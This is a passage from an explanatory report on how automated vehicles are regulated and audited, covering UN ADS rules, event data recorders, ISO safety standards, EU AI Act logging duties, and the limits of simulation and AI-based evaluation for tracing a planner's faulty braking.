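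The regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on a manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use, and its safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. A representative of Japan described it this way in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Cars must also carry a data recorder. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists time-stamped events, such as switching the system on or off, and more detailed data around collisions, including the car's motion and sensor information. A proposed amendment, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would require images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. These images would help investigators locate faults by letting them compare the logged objects with what was visibly on the road.

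In February 2026, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed provisions on "detected objects" and on the precision of recorded values, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). Precision matters because rounding the logged values can remove a difference that the planner used, as in the wet-road example.

These descriptions cover what a car records and how investigators retrieve it, but they include no requirement to show that a recorded object influenced the car's path. *Preparing for UN ADS regulation*, from the British transport research company TRL, explains that the detailed data can be used to answer questions such as "what happened?" and "how did the ADS [automated driving system] respond?" In the footbridge crash, the investigator could answer both questions, knowing that a pedestrian stood by the road and that the car braked, but still drew the wrong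 conclusion.

The regulation's general approach may explain the gap. Siddartha Khastgir, a vehicle-safety researcher quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls it "technology neutral". A rule that must also cover cars without an internal list of boxes can't easily demand proof that the boxes matter. But if a manufacturer's safety case cites readable outputs as a reason to trust its car, the approval authority could ask for intervention tests that support the claim.

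The main ISO standards for road vehicles concern how companies design a car and argue that it is safe. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a detector that misses pedestrians in heavy rain. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this kind of safety argument to AI components.

ISO 26262 recommends fault injection, which is close to an intervention. Testers deliberately corrupt parts of a system, for example by changing the values of variables, to see whether safety mechanisms catch the fault. Testers could use the same equipment to check whether a planner responds to its boxes, but that test would need a different criterion for success.

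The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. It sets minimum contents for the logs of only one type of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the time of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. These logging rules do not require a test of whether an intermediate output influenced the match.

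Another article of the Act comes closer to covering influence. People significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions, such as a refusal of credit, can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act doesn't specify what evidence must support that explanation.

These duties mostly don't apply to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle law, including the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles. When the Commission writes such rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account.

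### Auditing the car as a whole

There is a good case for auditing a car by its behaviour alone, because that is what affects other road users, and it can be measured whatever the network contains. If a fault caused no crashes in 170 million miles, we can be 95% confident that it causes fewer than about one crash per 57 million miles. A regulator deciding whether to allow the car on the road may reasonably prefer that figure to a set of accurate bounding boxes. But a crash rate doesn't help to reconstruct a decision, locate the faulty part or test a specific correction.

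An independent safety check can support all three tasks when it intervenes if it records the rule that the path broke and the values used to check it, as with the fact sheet in the driving experiments. It provides much less when it approves a path. A check that looked only for hazards ahead would have approved the braking under the footbridge, and its record would not explain why the planner chose to brake.

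Simulation can go further and test a correction to the whole system directly. Elluswamy describes rerunning old failures with new networks, including a case in which the car had passed too close to a pedestrian and the newer network moved aside earlier. Waymo warns, however, that replaying a recording is not enough, because the surrounding traffic doesn't react to what the car does. A car that no longer brakes under the footbridge soon reaches a position that the original cameras never recorded, so the simulator has to generate new sensor data and let the van respond.

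With a saved copy of the network, engineers can also reproduce the braking and edit the scene until they find the cause. They could have identified the shadow this way without reading any internal values, but they could not have told whether perception had confused the shadow with a barrier or the planner had misread features that distinguished the two. That distinction matters when different teams or suppliers are responsible for the parts, though it may not matter for a single network, since engineers would retrain all of it.

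These results depend on the simulator's accuracy. If it draws the shadow too faintly, the braking disappears and the fault appears to be fixed. The UN regulation addresses this risk by requiring virtual test tools to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). Waymo uses an AI "Critic" to evaluate its driving, partly so that the driver doesn't evaluate itself. But the driver, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model. If that model represents a hazard badly, the driver could respond badly to it, the simulator could omit it and the Critic could miss it.

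An outside auditor can use images from a crash recorder to establish what was on the road, but also needs access to the manufacturer's network and a simulator that works with it to rerun the decision.
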